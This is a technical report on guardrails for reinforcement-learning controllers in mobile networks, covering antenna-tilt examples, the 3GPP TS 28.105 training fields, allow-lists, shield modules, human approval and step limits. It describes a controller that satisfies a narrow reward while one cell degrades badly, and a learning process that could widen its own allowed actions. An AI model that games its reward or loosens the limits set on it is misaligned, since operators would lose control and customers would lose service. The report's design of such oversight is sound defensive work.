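# Guardrails on reinforcement-learning actions in network operations: allowed actions, impact limits and rollback

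## Learning controllers in live networks and why their actions are limited

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program by letting it act, observe the result and favour the actions that earn more reward. Network operators use it to adjust settings that engineers or fixed rules have traditionally managed, such as antenna tilt or transmitter power. The trained program, called the controller, may keep learning after it starts work, and its mistakes on a live network affect customers. Operators therefore use guardrails, which are limits on the controller's actions that other software or a person enforces regardless of what it has learned.

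Much of the published work concerns the radio access network (RAN), the base stations and antennas that connect phones to a mobile network. Each base station serves one or more cells, and each cell is the area that one antenna covers. Operators already tune cells automatically, using rules that experts write. According to Ericsson's *AI*, the equipment maker's account of two live trials, these rules are typically static and the same for every network, whereas an RL controller can learn what suits a particular network.

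### How a controller learns

Ericsson's *Bringing reinforcement learning solutions to action in telecom networks* describes the basic loop. At each time step, the controller reads the network's state, which is the set of measurements available to it, and chooses an action. The network carries out the action and returns the next state and a reward, a number that scores the result. The controller stores the state, action, reward and next state, and uses these accumulated records to revise its policy, the rule for choosing an action in each situation.

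For antenna tilt, the angle at which an antenna points below the horizon, Aumayr, Feghhi and colleagues (2020), in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Architecture for Antenna Tilt Optimisation*, wrote all of these parts out. The state of a cell is four numbers between 0 and 1: its present tilt, and three key performance indicators (KPIs, the measured quantities by which operators judge a network) that express the risk of poor coverage, insufficient capacity and poor signal quality. The action is −1, 0 or +1, a step in the tilt or no change. The reward is

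−log(1 + coverage² + capacity² + quality²),

which is zero when all three risks vanish and falls as any of them grows. With natural logarithms, a cell whose risks all stand at 0.2 earns −0.11. If its coverage risk rises to 0.6, it earns −0.36. In one version the policy was a neural network that estimated the reward to expect from each of the three actions, and the controller normally took the highest. The same policy served every cell, one cell at a time.

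Most controllers take account of rewards beyond the current step. In the standard definition, which *RLOps* (Li, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) sets out for mobile networks, the controller aims to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and the discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. At γ = 0.9, a reward three steps away has 73% of the weight of an immediate one. Aumayr and colleagues set γ to 0, so their controller counted only the immediate reward at each step.

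A new controller's estimates are poor, and it can improve them only by finding out what its actions do. It therefore sometimes explores, which means taking an action whose result is uncertain, often one picked at random. Exploration is the main reason RL needs guardrails that a fixed rule does not. Aumayr and colleagues simulated 21 cells with 2,000 phones and let an unrestricted controller learn from scratch. Its coverage risk started much higher than that of the established program used for comparison, and improved only as the controller gained experience.

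### A tilt controller for 36 cells

In this example, an operator lets an RL controller adjust the antenna tilt of 36 neighbouring cells. The figures are invented, but the actions follow the pattern of Aumayr and colleagues. Each antenna can tilt from 0 to 10 degrees and is currently at 4. Once an hour, the controller may change each cell's tilt by −1, 0 or +1 degree. Each cell carries 2,000 calls an hour, and the network normally drops 0.50% of them. The operator has set a limit of 0.60% on dropped calls.

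One cell therefore normally drops ten calls an hour, and the limit is twelve. Across all 36 cells, the same percentages give 360 and 432 dropped calls out of 72,000. This margin is narrow, but the controller can choose from about 150 quadrillion combinations of actions every hour, because it has three choices in each of 36 cells. Small steps also add up, since six upward steps in a row take an antenna from 4 degrees to 10.

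### Learning on the network and learning from records

A controller learns online when it learns by acting on its environment. In offline learning, it trains on a fixed set of recorded data without acting on the network. Each record holds a state, an action, the reward and the next state. Offline learning is safer at the start, but it is limited by what the records cover. If engineers have only ever used tilts between 3 and 5 degrees in the 36 cells, the data contain no evidence about 9 degrees, and a poorly designed algorithm may still assign 9 degrees a high value by extrapolation. Ericsson's *Online and offline Reinforcement Learning* says that offline algorithms must guard against overestimating rarely recorded actions in this way. It adds that offline training produces a static policy, which does not adapt by itself when the network changes.

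The same article says online exploration in live radio networks is "typically deemed too risky to be of practical value". *Remote Electrical Tilt Optimization via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2020) likewise reported that operators had kept RL tilt control off real networks because it might degrade service. Its remedy was to learn offline from records of a tilt controller already known to be safe.

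Operators have since adopted a compromise in which they train the controller on a simulator or a digital twin before using it on the real network. A digital twin is a simulation of a particular network that its operator keeps up to date with data. Ericsson took this approach with the Spanish operator MásMóvil in Malaga. After training in a simulator, the controller adjusted the tilt of 127 of the area's 267 cells and went on learning from the results. It made eight rounds of changes in five weeks, and no expert filtered them beforehand. Download speeds in busy hours rose by 12%. At Swisscom, in Switzerland, Ericsson allowed no live exploration of transmit power because, according to its *Digital twins*, experiments with radiated power could have degraded the service and broken the regulations that the project was trying to meet. The controller instead ran through thousands of rounds on a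 digital twin, and engineers then installed only the final values.

Both results are successes reported by the supplier, so they provide little evidence of how often such a controller goes wrong. They do show that the risk to customers from "online" learning varies widely. Eight cautious rounds by a trained controller expose customers to far less risk than random tilting by an untrained one.

### What controllers adjust, and how fast

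The fastest controllers make decisions every few milliseconds. They handle link adaptation, which means choosing how densely to pack data into the radio signal for each phone. In field tests on Optus's 5G network in Australia, Ericsson measured throughput gains of more than 20% from RL-based link adaptation in medium to poor radio conditions. BT has since put Ericsson's AI scheduler for link adaptation into commercial service across London, after a trial in September 2026. Voice&Data's *BT and Ericsson deploy AI scheduler across EE's London network* reports a 26% gain in average download throughput but doesn't name the learning method.

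Researchers have also applied RL outside the radio network. *From Simulation to Reality* (2026), a paper on link adaptation, cites work on internet congestion control and data-centre traffic. In congestion control, the controller governs how fast a sender transmits, for instance by adjusting the congestion window, which is the amount of data that may be in transit before an acknowledgement comes back. In data centres, it can choose routes for large flows.

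Other settings change more slowly. The division of capacity between network slices, the virtual networks an operator reserves for particular services, changes over minutes. Handover offsets set the margin by which a neighbouring cell's signal must beat the current one before a call moves to it. In *Cells on Autopilot*, Illian, Khalili and colleagues (2026) tuned the related parameters that decide which cell a phone selects. Operators usually set these by hand and rarely revisit them. In a study with real-world data, the RL controller outperformed conventional adjustments by up to 167%. Antenna tilt changes even more slowly. Ericsson puts the tilt control loop at up to a few hours, and the Malaga trial averaged one round of changes every four or five days.

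The kind of risk a controller poses depends on how often it makes decisions. A controller that decides every five milliseconds makes 720,000 decisions an hour, far too many for anyone to inspect, but a poor decision affects only a brief transmission. The tilt controller makes 36 decisions an hour, and each one affects every phone in the cell until something changes it.

### Why a wrong action matters

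Networks leave little room for experiments because customers are using them during any change. Even ordinary changes by people, without RL, go wrong. Outshift, a unit of Cisco, describes a major outage at Swisscom that began with a subtle configuration error missed by conventional testing, with no RL involved. A controller that changes settings every hour gives such errors many more chances to occur.

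A change in one cell also affects its neighbours. If one of the 36 antennas tilts down from 4 to 5 degrees, its signal grows stronger close by and interferes less with the cells around it. However, phones at the edge may lose the signal, and a neighbouring cell then has to serve them from further away. In Malaga, Ericsson calculated each cell's reward from its closest neighbours' results as well as its own, and for this it also monitored the 140 cells that the controller could not change. This discourages changes that improve one cell but make its neighbours worse. It does not fully show which change caused which result, because all 36 cells may change tilt in the same hour, and a rise in dropped calls in one can come from a change in another nearby.

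Harm may take time to show. When a cell is expected to drop ten calls an hour, chance alone can easily make the count seven or thirteen, so one hour's count is weak evidence of what the last change in antenna tilt did. Traffic also shifts, and a tilt that works in the evening may fail during the morning rush. By then the controller has taken a dozen more steps. If its discount factor is 0, harm that appears two steps later never counts against the action that caused it.

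The hardest problem is a reward that leaves something out. Suppose the controller is rewarded only for reducing the total number of dropped calls in the 36-cell area. It finds settings under which 35 cells drop nine calls an hour instead of ten, while the last one drops 40. The reward improves because the total falls from 360 to 355, but customers of that one cell now lose 2% of their calls. More training will not fix this, because the controller is already doing what it is rewarded for. A broader reward helps, but designers can include only the harms they have thought of and can measure. NGMN Alliance's *Network Automation and Autonomy Phase III* (2026), a paper from an association of mobile operators, finds the same fault in existing radio optimisation software, which often improves isolated measures without accounting for the rest of the network.

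Operators manage these risks with four kinds of limit. An allow-list defines the only actions the controller may take. Parameter ranges and time intervals restrict the values a setting may take, how much it may change at once and how often. An impact limit, such as the 0.60% for dropped calls, caps how much a KPI may worsen, whether the change is predicted or measured. The fourth is a defined response to a breach, such as a rollback to earlier settings or a fallback to a rule-based program. The mobile standards body 3GPP provides ways to specify some of these limits. A component called a shield can check each proposed action against them, and constrained RL trains the controller to stay within them.

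### How much autonomy operators grant in late 2026

The industry association TM Forum grades network automation on a scale that ends at Level 5, full autonomy. In August 2026, the NGMN Alliance placed most operators at Level 2 or 3, where software automates tasks within separate parts of the network and its decisions still need at least human approval. At Level 4, the next target, software would act across those parts with minimal human intervention. Level 4 certifications rose within a year from 15 at six operators to 53 at 20 operators, according to TM Forum figures in TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026). Of the 53, 87% are in Asia. Operators average more than two certifications each, so a certification evidently covers one area of work rather than a whole network.

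Tomás (2026) reported in October, in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation*, that Deutsche Telekom is extending automation from the radio network to the rest of its operations but still requires human approval for critical changes. Human approval suits an antenna tilt change, but it cannot work for link adaptation, where the decision is out of date before anyone could read it. Limits on link adaptation therefore have to be built into the software from the start.

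TM Forum (2026) surveyed 130 operators and found that 72% believed their AI was trustworthy, but only 14% could produce evidence for it. For Level 4 radio optimisation, NGMN Alliance says operators need "no KPI degradation" to trust the software. Taken literally, this standard would rule out exploration, since any action with an uncertain result could make something worse. A limit such as 0.60% on a KPI that is normally 0.50% is more workable because it sets how much degradation the operator will accept.

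Most of the publicity now goes to agents built on large language models rather than to RL controllers. Deutsche Telekom's *AI agents for mobile network* (2025) describes one that runs on Google's Gemini 2.5. It searches public sources for coming events, estimates whether nearby antennas can handle the crowd's traffic, and can make changes itself, such as reallocating capacity. Such an agent works from text and general knowledge and plans its steps afresh for each case, whereas an RL controller follows a policy learned from numerical rewards on one narrow task. NGMN Alliance expects the two to work together, with language-model agents handling slower and more complex decisions and using existing control software as tools.

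The term "agentic AI" does not reliably distinguish language-model agents from reinforcement-learning controllers. SNS JU's *The AI/ML landscape for smart networks and services* (2025), a white paper from a European research partnership, ties the term mainly to reinforcement learning, and Telenor uses it for a system that learned in simulation to balance radio capacity against power consumption. The set of actions the software can request matters more than the label when writing limits. The tilt controller has three possible actions per cell, and an operator can examine each in advance, whereas a language-model agent composes its own requests and can attempt anything its tools and permissions allow.

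## What the mobile standard lets an operator specify

3GPP is a partnership of seven regional standards bodies that writes the technical specifications for mobile networks and issues them in numbered releases. Companies send delegates to its working groups and propose text, which a group may accept, change or drop. A proposal is therefore not part of the standard by itself, even when several large equipment makers sign it.

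TS 28.105, on the management of machine learning, is the 3GPP specification that covers RL. ETSI, the European partner in 3GPP, republished version 19.3.0, part of Release 19, in October 2025 as *5G; Management and orchestration; Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) management* (2025).

TS 28.105 treats training as a service between two parties. The consumer requests the training and sets its conditions, and the producer carries it out and reports the result. For the tilt controller, the consumer is the operator, or management software acting on its behalf, and the producer is the training system, which may come from a supplier. An operator can use the standard to set a limit only if the limit can be expressed in the messages between these two parties.

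### The exploration clause

Clause 6.2b.2.16 describes possible harm to the live network as RL's main drawback and identifies exploration as a cause. It calls for two safeguards. The controller should explore only within a "controlled configuration range", so that its actions do not violate the network's performance requirements. A set of fallback actions should also be in place in case the controller behaves unexpectedly.

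The clause's three examples of fallback are switching to a solution that does not use RL, going back to the last time step, and ending the RL process. These can leave the network in different states. Suppose the RL controller tilts an antenna from 4 degrees to 5 and then to 6, and the cell begins to drop more calls. A rule-based program that takes over would start from 6 degrees. Going back one time step would return the antenna to 5, which may already have been too steep. Ending the RL process would leave it at 6 until someone changes it. The clause does not rank the options or tie them to particular conditions.

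To end the process, an operator must deactivate the policy as well as stop online training. TS 28.105 divides a controller into a component that trains the policy and a component that uses the policy to choose actions, and the second component keeps working when training stops. If an operator suspends training while the antenna is at 6 degrees, the controller can still move it to 7 an hour later.

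Eight requirements accompany the clause:

| Requirement | What the training system should let the operator do |
|---|---|
| REQ-RL_TRAIN_01 | Ask whether the system offers RL training |
| REQ-RL_TRAIN_02 | Find out which modes it offers, online or offline |
| REQ-RL_TRAIN_03 | Look up the type and scope of the environment for which it trained an existing policy |
| REQ-RL_TRAIN_04 | Choose the type of environment for a new policy |
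| REQ-RL_TRAIN_05 | Set the scope of that environment |
| REQ-RL_TRAIN_06 | State network performance requirements for the training |
| REQ-RL_TRAIN_07 | Specify the configuration range that the controller may explore |
| REQ-RL_TRAIN_08 | State which network entities the controller's actions may affect |

The environment is whatever the controller acts on, either a simulation or a live network. Its scope can be a geographical area or a time window, among other things. The clause suggests expressing performance requirements as a lower bound, an acceptable range or a maximum rate of deterioration. For example, an operator could set a minimum download speed or require that dropped calls stay below 0.60%.

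All eight requirements use "should", which in standards drafting marks a recommendation, while "shall" marks an obligation. A supplier can therefore conform to TS 28.105 without offering any of the eight. The specification does use "shall" for its general controls over training, so a conforming system must let the operator start, suspend and restart training, and set KPI thresholds that trigger retraining. The operator of the 36 cells can count on being able to suspend training, but not on being able to specify which tilts are acceptable. Retraining can't replace such a limit, because it improves the policy later and doesn't correct an antenna that is already at the wrong angle.

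Another note in the clause leaves rewards, states and actions outside standardisation. 3GPP may define the KPIs that go into a reward, but each supplier decides how to calculate the reward from them. Two suppliers' tilt controllers could both conform even if one moves antennas in one-degree steps and the other in three-degree steps.

### Four fields in the training request

A requirement describes a capability in words. For two systems to use it, they also need a data model, which fixes the names and contents of the fields they exchange. In TS 28.105, the fields for RL form a data type called RLRequirement (clause 7.4.18), which goes into the operator's training request. It has four fields:

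- rLEnvironmentType selects simulation environments, real network environments or both.
- rLEnvironmentScope gives the network entities, geographical area or time window for the RL process.
- rLImpactedScope uses the same format for the entities that the controller's actions may affect.
- rLPerformanceRequirements holds a list of thresholds for network performance during training.

The operator can set all four fields and change them later. However, the data model marks each as optional, so a supplier may leave any of them out.

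The two scope fields matter for antenna tilt because a change in one cell affects its neighbours. An operator would naturally list the 36 cells in rLEnvironmentScope, and those cells plus the surrounding ones in rLImpactedScope. The specification's attribute table separates the fields this way, but its definition of RLRequirement contradicts the table by describing rLEnvironmentScope as covering both the entities in the RL process and any others that its actions affect. A supplier who follows the definition could therefore read a list of 36 cells as a promise that no other cell will be affected, while one who follows the table would read it only as a list of the cells to work on. The operator should agree on the meaning with the supplier before relying on either field.

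The thresholds in rLPerformanceRequirements come closest to an impact limit. According to ETSI's text, they express how much degradation the operator will tolerate. Training can continue while performance stays within them, and the producer can determine the fallback if it does not. For example, if dropped calls in one of the 36 cells pass 0.60%, the producer might restore the previous tilt, hand the cell to a rule-based program or stop learning. RLRequirement has no field for the operator to choose among these.

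The thresholds also apply only to training. If the supplier trains the tilt policy in a simulator and then installs it on the live network, where it chooses tilts but no longer learns, the 0.60% threshold no longer applies, because it was part of the training request. TS 28.105 has separate provisions for this stage, which require the supplier to let the operator see how well the policy is performing and which actions have followed from its decisions. The operator still needs its own rule for acting on that information.

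### The missing action range

None of the four fields carries the configuration range from REQ-RL_TRAIN_07. The specification recommends that an operator be able to set such a range, for example a tilt between 0 and 10 degrees, but defines no place for it in the request.

Earlier drafts did have a field for allowed actions. Before writing the Release 19 text, 3GPP ran a study, TR 28.858. In an October 2024 submission to that study, ZTE, Huawei, Nokia and Samsung's *Add New Requirements and Possible Solution to the Reinforcement Learning Use Case* (2024) proposed a version of RLRequirement that also had four fields. Three of them correspond to fields in the published version. The fourth was RLConfigurationScope, defined as "the range of actions that the agent is allowed to take". A proposal the following month, Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia's *add evaluation and conclusions for conflict management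 of reinforcement learning* (2024), dealt mainly with controllers that disturb each other's training, and its draft text still included the field. By version 19.3.0, rLImpactedScope had replaced it, so an operator can now state where effects may fall but not which actions may cause them.

3GPP strengthened the wording of the exploration safeguard but dropped the field that would have carried it. The 2024 drafts specified "a controlled environment or a stable training configuration", which could mean little more than a low rate of random actions. The published clause specifies a range that the controller may act upon, which is a much more definite limit.

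The standard may lack a field for permitted actions because actions were left outside standardisation, and such a field needs a common way of describing them. This explanation is only partly convincing. ZTE, Huawei, Nokia and Samsung described actions as changes to adjustable network parameters, such as transmission power, and setting a minimum and maximum for a named parameter would require no agreement about how the controller works internally.

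The four companies also argued in their rationale that the operator should be able to specify the conditions for fallback during exploration. But the field definitions in the same proposal let the producer choose the fallback action, as does the published specification.

3GPP has updated TS 28.105 since October 2025. Nokia's *Use case ambiguities and descriptions* (2026), a request for corrections, lists 19.4.0 as the current version in February 2026. A later update, ruiyue's *Replace TS28105_AiMlNrm.yaml with the latest version in R19*, moved the machine-readable data model from 19.4.0 to 19.5.0. It rearranged several fields for training requests and reports but did not change RLRequirement.

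### Online learning and the live network

According to another note in the RL clause, Release 19 does not support RL in online mode. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the text, which lets the operator choose a real network as the training environment. Under REQ-RL_TRAIN_02, the training system reports whether it offers online RL. The definition of rLPerformanceRequirements also refers to online training and to the performance of the operational network during that training.

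3GPP probably defined the fields for online learning before it had worked out the procedures, although TS 28.105 gives no reason for the note. Part of the conflict would also disappear if "environment" meant the network a policy is intended for, rather than the one where it trains. A system could then train offline on records from the 36 live cells, and the live network would still count as its environment. But the performance thresholds would have no purpose under this reading, because offline training cannot degrade service.

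The drafts also confused the distinction between online and offline learning with the one between real and simulated networks. In the October 2024 proposal, the companies gave the environment type two values, "Online" for a real network and "Offline" for a simulation. The published specification separates the two distinctions, so online learning can take place on a live network or in a simulator. Read literally, the note therefore excludes a controller that learns by trial and error in a simulator, as Ericsson's did before its live rounds in Malaga. 3GPP presumably did not intend this, because actions in a simulator do not affect customers.

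The note means that conformance to Release 19 is not evidence that a supplier can manage live learning safely. An operator that wants the tilt controller to keep learning on the 36 cells can still use the field names as a shared vocabulary, but it has to agree with the supplier on the behaviour they refer to. It also gives up some protection, because a policy trained offline can go through testing and emulation before it reaches the network, whereas ETSI's text acknowledges that online learning may not include these as distinct steps.

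### Reports of possible side effects

TS 28.105 has a separate record, PotentialImpactInfo, for the effects a controller's decisions may have on the network. It has two mandatory fields. impactedScope identifies what a decision may affect, as a list of network functions, a geographical area or a time window. impactedPM names the performance measurements or KPIs that may change. For a decision to change an antenna's tilt, the record could list a cell and its neighbours in impactedScope and the dropped-call rate in impactedPM.

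The operator can read this record but cannot write to it, so it serves as a warning and cannot be used to set a limit. It has no field for the size or probability of an effect, so a record that names the dropped-call rate could refer to a rise from 0.50% to 0.51% or a rise to 5%. The direction of the effect is also uncertain, because one definition in the specification refers to measures that a decision may affect in a "non-optimal way", while another includes measures that may improve. Because impactedScope takes only one of its three forms at a time, a single record cannot warn about twelve named cells during the evening peak.

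The operator can still use the record to check whether it has set limits on the right measures. For example, the operator might have a threshold only for dropped calls, while the supplier's record also lists download throughput. The operator then knows that the controller may reduce throughput without breaching a threshold, and can add one for throughput.

The specification also provides a confidence score from 0 to 100 for how dependable an individual decision is, where 0 means the decision is unusable. The score does not estimate harm. A decision to tilt an antenna down could score highly because it is very likely to improve the antenna's own cell, even if the controller has no information about the neighbouring cell.

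TS 28.105 allows software that carries out a controller's decisions not to act on them, for example when confidence in a decision is low or the decision might conflict with another action. An operator can add its own checks at this point and still comply with the standard, which does not supply them.

### Targets and constraints

3GPP is studying further work on machine learning for Release 20, under the number TR 28.882. Such a study gathers use cases and possible solutions that a working group may later turn into specification text. NEC's *Revised Study on AI/ML management phase 3* (2025) sets out the plan. The first outline of the report, 3GPP's *Study on Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning (AI/ML) management Phase 3* (2025), carries a notice that 3GPP's partners have not approved it and that nobody is to implement it. NEC's *Discussion on management support for Two-sided AI/ML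 Model training* (2026) describes the study as ongoing in February 2026, when the draft was at version 0.2.0.

One proposal in the study, Ericsson's *Use case on enhancing Reinforcement Learning with performance targets*, argues that the thresholds in TS 28.105 mark only safe boundaries and do not specify what a training system should improve. Ericsson developed the argument in *Add solution for use case on RL with performance targets* (2026), which it submitted for approval at the working group's February meeting. Both documents are proposals by one supplier.

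Ericsson distinguishes targets, which are quantities a controller should push as far as it can in one direction, from constraints, which limit what it may do in the process. In Ericsson's example, a controller chooses a path for data through a network. The target is to minimise latency, the delay along the path, and the constraints are throughput above 5 Gbps and packet loss below 0.01%.

Some invented figures show why the controller needs both the target and the constraints. Suppose three paths are available, all with negligible packet loss. Path A has a latency of 4 milliseconds and carries 3 Gbps, path B takes 7 milliseconds and carries 8 Gbps, and path C takes 9 milliseconds and carries 10 Gbps. With only the target, the controller chooses A, whose throughput is too low. The constraints rule out A but give no reason to prefer B to C. With both, the controller chooses B because it has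 the lowest latency of the paths that meet the constraints.

Ericsson gives two reasons not to write the target as another constraint. First, the best achievable value is often unknown until the controller has explored. If the operator demands a latency below 5 milliseconds, no path in the example satisfies all the constraints, and training may produce no usable policy. A limit that is too lax can yield a trivial policy. Second, constraints are often binary. With a limit of 10 milliseconds, paths B and C both pass, and training does not reward cutting latency from 9 milliseconds to 7.

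The argument is sound as far as the data model goes. The exploration clause does allow the operator to name the performance metrics it cares about, as guidance for the reward, but RLRequirement has no field for them. Ericsson proposes a new field, rlPerformanceTargets, and sets out four ways to fill it:

1. The operator names a metric and a direction, up or down, and the training system decides when the result is good enough.
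2. The operator gives a concrete value, and the training system may stop optimising once it gets there.
3. The operator chooses between these two forms.
4. The operator uses an existing 3GPP format that also attaches a context to each target, such as day or night traffic, so that one policy can serve several situations.

If the operator of the 36 cells entered "dropped calls below 0.60%" as a target value, the network would meet it from the start, because it normally drops 0.50% of calls. The training system would have nothing to improve and could let performance slip. The operator could instead enter 0.60% as a constraint and add a separate target of "dropped calls, down", which would push the controller to stay well below the limit.

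Ericsson's proposal would not make the limits firmer. The training system would not be committed to meeting the targets, and would itself determine how to resolve conflicts between them. The proposal also describes constraints as preferences for the producer to consider, and it adds no fields for permitted actions or fallback. Its main value for safety is indirect, because an operator that sets the target itself knows what the controller is optimizing for and can look for ways this might go wrong.

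### A specification for the 36 cells

Suppose the operator wants the tilt controller to keep learning on the live network after training in a simulator. The table lists the limits the operator would need to state and the fields that TS 28.105 version 19.3.0 provides for them.

| What the operator needs to state | Entry for the 36 cells | Field in RLRequirement |
|---|---|---|
| Training environment | Real network | rLEnvironmentType |
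| Cells the controller may change | The 36 cells, by name | rLEnvironmentScope |
| Cells its actions may affect | The 36 cells and their neighbours | rLImpactedScope |
| Impact limit | Dropped calls no higher than 0.60% | rLPerformanceRequirements |
| Allowed actions | Tilt by −1, 0 or +1 degree, and nothing else | None |
| Parameter range | 0 to 10 degrees | None |
| Time interval | One change per cell per hour | None |
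| Counting rule for the limit | Each cell separately, over a stated period | None |
| Response to a breach | A named fallback, with the settings to restore | None |
| Target | Reduce dropped calls | None; Ericsson has proposed one |

The entries with a field still need an agreement with the supplier. The operator has to confirm that the supplier's system accepts the optional fields, that both parties interpret the two scopes the same way, and that the system can handle live learning, which Release 19 does not support. If the controller stops learning but keeps choosing tilts, the operator also needs a version of the impact limit that still applies then.

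Of the entries that have no field in the standard, the counting rule is the easiest to overlook. The controller that improves 35 cells while making the last one worse keeps the area's average at 0.49%, so a supplier who applied the threshold to the whole area would report full compliance even though the worst cell dropped 2% of its calls. The operator also has to set the period over which dropped calls are counted, because one hour's count in a single cell can exceed the limit by chance.

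The operator has to set the allowed actions, the range and the interval in its own software or in its contract with the supplier. A contract can require the supplier to keep every antenna between 0 and 10 degrees, but only software between the controller and the antennas can block a request for 11 degrees.

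## Choosing the allowed actions, parameter ranges and time intervals

An operator can set these limits by deciding first which actions the controller may take, then which values and step sizes each action may use, and finally how often and when it may act. The operator also has to choose how software will enforce each limit, because the method affects both safety and learning. The mobile standard recommends a configuration range but has no field for one, so the operator has to set these limits itself.

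There is little published guidance on these choices. The most specific comes from a patent and three 2026 Internet-Drafts. Internet-Drafts are working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols, and they expire within six months unless renewed. All three are individual proposals without IETF endorsement. They are written for agents built on large language models, so an operator has to adapt them for an RL controller.

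### Listing and sorting the actions

The list should start with everything the controller's account on the equipment could do, whatever its designers intended. A tilt controller may have only three outputs, but a software fault can turn an output into a different command, and the same account may have permission to restart a base station. The operator can sort the actions by whether it can reverse them, how many customers they reach, and whether they could cut its own access to the equipment. For the 36 cells, the result might look like this:

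| Action | Can the operator reverse it? | Reach | Could it cut the operator's access? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change tilt by one degree | Yes, with one command | One cell and its neighbours | No | Allow |
| Change tilt by several degrees at once | Yes, with one command | One cell and its neighbours, more severely | No | Require approval |
| Switch a cell off | Yes, after a delay | Every phone in the cell | No | Require approval |
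| Restart a base station | No, the restart has to finish | All cells on the station | Yes, for some minutes | Refuse |
| Change the station's management address | Perhaps only by a site visit | All cells on the station | Yes | Refuse |

Reversible actions still need limits on size and frequency, because they can cause harm that remains after the setting is restored. For example, one command can return an antenna's tilt from 6 degrees to 4, but it can't restore the calls that customers lost because of the change.

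Loss of access is a separate test because the command to undo a change usually travels over the connection that the change has broken. *Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management* (Smith and Pai, 2026), a draft from the network software company Arrcus, forbids the agent from ever changing management access. Smith and Pai's software protects connections whose names contain "mgmt", "management" or "loopback". It also checks a list from the operator, because naming habits differ between suppliers. The agent may not change login controls or routing policies either, since both can lock the operator out indirectly.

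### Allow-lists, prohibitions and approval

Unlike a list of prohibitions, an allow-list blocks every action that is not on it, which matters most for actions that nobody thought of. Smith and Pai give ten absolute prohibitions, including ones against deleting any section of a device's configuration, running arbitrary commands and shutting down all of a device's interfaces at once. Taken alone, the last prohibition would let an agent shut down all the interfaces but one. None of the ten would stop a controller from tilting all 36 antennas to 10 degrees.

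Smith and Pai's scheme relies mainly on an allow-list and uses prohibitions as a backup. Developers write a fixed registry of the actions the software can perform, listing each action's parameters, risk level and reversibility. The operator then selects the actions it approves for its own network. The agent may perform an action only if it appears on both lists and the operator's block list doesn't prohibit it. The block list helps when an entry on the allow-list is too broad. For example, an operator might allow all changes to "antenna settings" without noticing that the group includes the network address of the motor that tilts the antenna. A prohibition on changing addresses would still block that change.

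Human approval suits actions that are sometimes right but too risky to automate. Smith and Pai grade each action as low, medium or high risk, and by default the agent needs approval only for high-risk actions. Their examples of high risk include changing a routing metric, a number that influences which path traffic takes. A new tilt, like a new routing metric, stays in place until something changes it, so a strict reading would make every tilt step high risk. If each request took an engineer two minutes, the controller's 36 hourly decisions would require 72 minutes of work every hour. Wu, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2026), in *Problem Statement for Observability, Intervention and Control (I&C) in Multi-Agent Autonomous Networks*, write more generally that agents usually work too fast and make too many decisions for people to review every one. The operator of the 36 cells would do better to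 classify one-degree steps as medium risk and require approval only for larger ones.

Smith and Pai also propose a principle of minimum necessary action, under which the agent should prefer the least disruptive remedy. They order the actions from an alert, which changes nothing, through soft and hard resets to switching an interface on or off and adjusting a routing metric. Each action may affect only one interface, connection or other resource. The agent may not attempt a sequence in which later steps depend on the results of earlier ones.

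The ban on sequences suits RL controllers that don't plan ahead, such as Aumayr and colleagues' tilt controller, which has a discount factor of 0, better than those that do. A controller with a discount factor of 0.9 may choose an action with a poor immediate result because it is predicted to lead to a better one three steps later. If a limit then blocks the second step, the network is left with the poor result and doesn't get the later improvement. An operator that sets tight limits on sequences should therefore train the controller under the same limits.

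### Ciena's safeguard for a closed loop

*Systems and Methods for Safeguarding Artificial Intelligence-Based Network Control* (Ong, Côté and colleagues, 2024), a European patent held by the equipment maker Ciena, describes two restrictions on a closed RL loop, in which the program acts on the network without needing a person's approval. The loop's designers define the "allowed network actions" as well as the rewards, and the program may experiment only with actions that the operator's policies permit.

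The second restriction is a safeguard module between the program and the software that carries out its changes. The module can allow, block or modify each action, or request a person's confirmation if the action is ambiguous, might affect critical services or has legal implications. It is a shield, as this report uses the term, and stays the same when the operator replaces the program.

Ong and colleagues give reasons not to rely on the program's training. The reward may stop influencing its choices as it learns, and success in a small test network does not show how it will behave in a larger one. They also describe a neural network that estimated a property of optical fibre to within 0.2 decibels in more than 99.9% of cases but made seemingly unbounded errors in the rest. If one in a thousand of the 36-cell controller's 864 daily decisions were badly wrong, it would make nearly one bad decision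 a day.

The patent weakens its design by allowing the operational policies to change in response to the network's state and the results of earlier actions. If the learning process can widen the set of allowed actions, the set no longer limits it. Smith and Pai forbid an agent to change its own rules. In *Architecture and Requirements for Observability, Control and Intervention of Network Management Agents*, Ma, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2026) want limits to adjust to the network's condition, but their example tightens a limit, so that an agent that could change settings may now only read them. A workable compromise is to let software tighten a limit and later restore it, but to let only a person widen it beyond the approved value.

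A patent has to describe an invention but need not show how well it performs. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that the module will sometimes block good actions and may make the network less efficient. They argue that an operator may accept this to avoid major failures.

### Ranges and step sizes

The equipment determines the widest possible range, which is 0 to 10 degrees of tilt for the 36 antennas. Values at the edge of a range sometimes need separate treatment. Smith and Pai allow link costs from 1 to 65534 in OSPF, a protocol that routers use to choose paths, but recommend human approval for 65535 because it has a special meaning in the protocol. A tilt of 0 degrees is a milder case, since the antenna then points at the horizon and its signal can interfere with cells well outside the 36.

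A step limit restricts each change but not the total. With one-degree steps every hour, an antenna at 0 degrees can reach 10 degrees in ten hours while every step stays within the limits. The operator therefore also needs a daily net limit, such as two degrees in either direction. An antenna that starts the day at 4 degrees can then move only between 2 and 6. Because the limit is on net change, a step up followed by an equal step down doesn't count toward it.

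The operator also has to choose the tilt from which the limit is measured. If a 2-degree limit is measured from the antenna's tilt at midnight, the antenna can move from 4 to 6 degrees on the first day, to 8 on the second and to 10 on the third. Measuring from the last tilt an engineer approved prevents this. The antenna then stays between 2 and 6 degrees until an engineer approves a new tilt, which might happen in a daily review.

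### Limits that depend on the state or on several settings

Some actions are safe only in certain conditions, which a fixed range cannot account for. In *Towards Scalable O-RAN Resource Management* (2025), a study of controllers for radio networks built from interchangeable parts, the controller chooses how to divide each radio unit's processing between sites. One option works only if the unit has a direct link to a particular kind of site, so the software removes that option for units without the link.

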